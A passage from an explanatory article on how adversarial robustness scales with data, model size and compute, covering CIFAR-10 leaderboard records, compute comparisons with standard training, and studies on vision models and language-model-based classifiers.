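Some of the remaining errors may be due to the images rather than the network. Bartoldson and colleagues showed three people the 2,629 perturbed test images that their best network got wrong, and concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Assuming people would get all the other images right, their average accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The three people were members of the research team, so this is only a rough estimate.

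### Other kinds of models

Two later studies suggest that these figures don't carry over directly to other models. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 existing vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Tenfold more data lowered the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold larger model lowered it by 13.4%. The models were trained by various methods, and some trained on smaller, carefully chosen datasets were more robust than others trained on far more data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained all their networks in the same way, but this study compared finished models, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effects of their other differences.

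*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a more favorable result for larger models. It trains text classifiers built on language models to resist an attack, and measures the compute needed to push the attack's success rate below 10%. In its spam-detection experiment, this compute grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The defense used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training for the smallest model, and 0.03% for the largest. Training with a weaker attack did not reach the target at any model size. These low percentages depend on having a pretrained model and a fixed target, while the CIFAR-10 records come from networks trained adversarially from scratch.

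### The record and a standard classifier

Debenedetti and colleagues report that the best AutoAttack accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard rose from 44%, for the network of Mądry and colleagues, to 71% in 2023. The network with 73.71% accuracy set a record in 2024, and later entries may have passed it.

That network classifies 93.68% of clean images correctly, about the same as the ResNet-18 that Li and colleagues trained in the standard way for 100 epochs. Even a larger standard classifier takes far less compute. A WRN-28-10 needs about 10.5 billion operations for a forward run on one image, so 200 epochs of standard training take around 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. The record network took about 4,500 times as many:

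$$4{,}500\ \approx\ \underbrace{9}_{\text{attack and TRADES}}\times\underbrace{50}_{\text{more images}}\times\underbrace{10}_{\text{larger network}}$$

Each update takes nine times as much compute as in standard training, and the longer run and larger network account for the remaining factor of 500. A smaller budget can achieve most of the same robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with 20 million generated images. A 400-epoch run reached 63.8% with about 18 times the compute of the standard run, and a 2,400-epoch run reached 67.3% with about 108 times.
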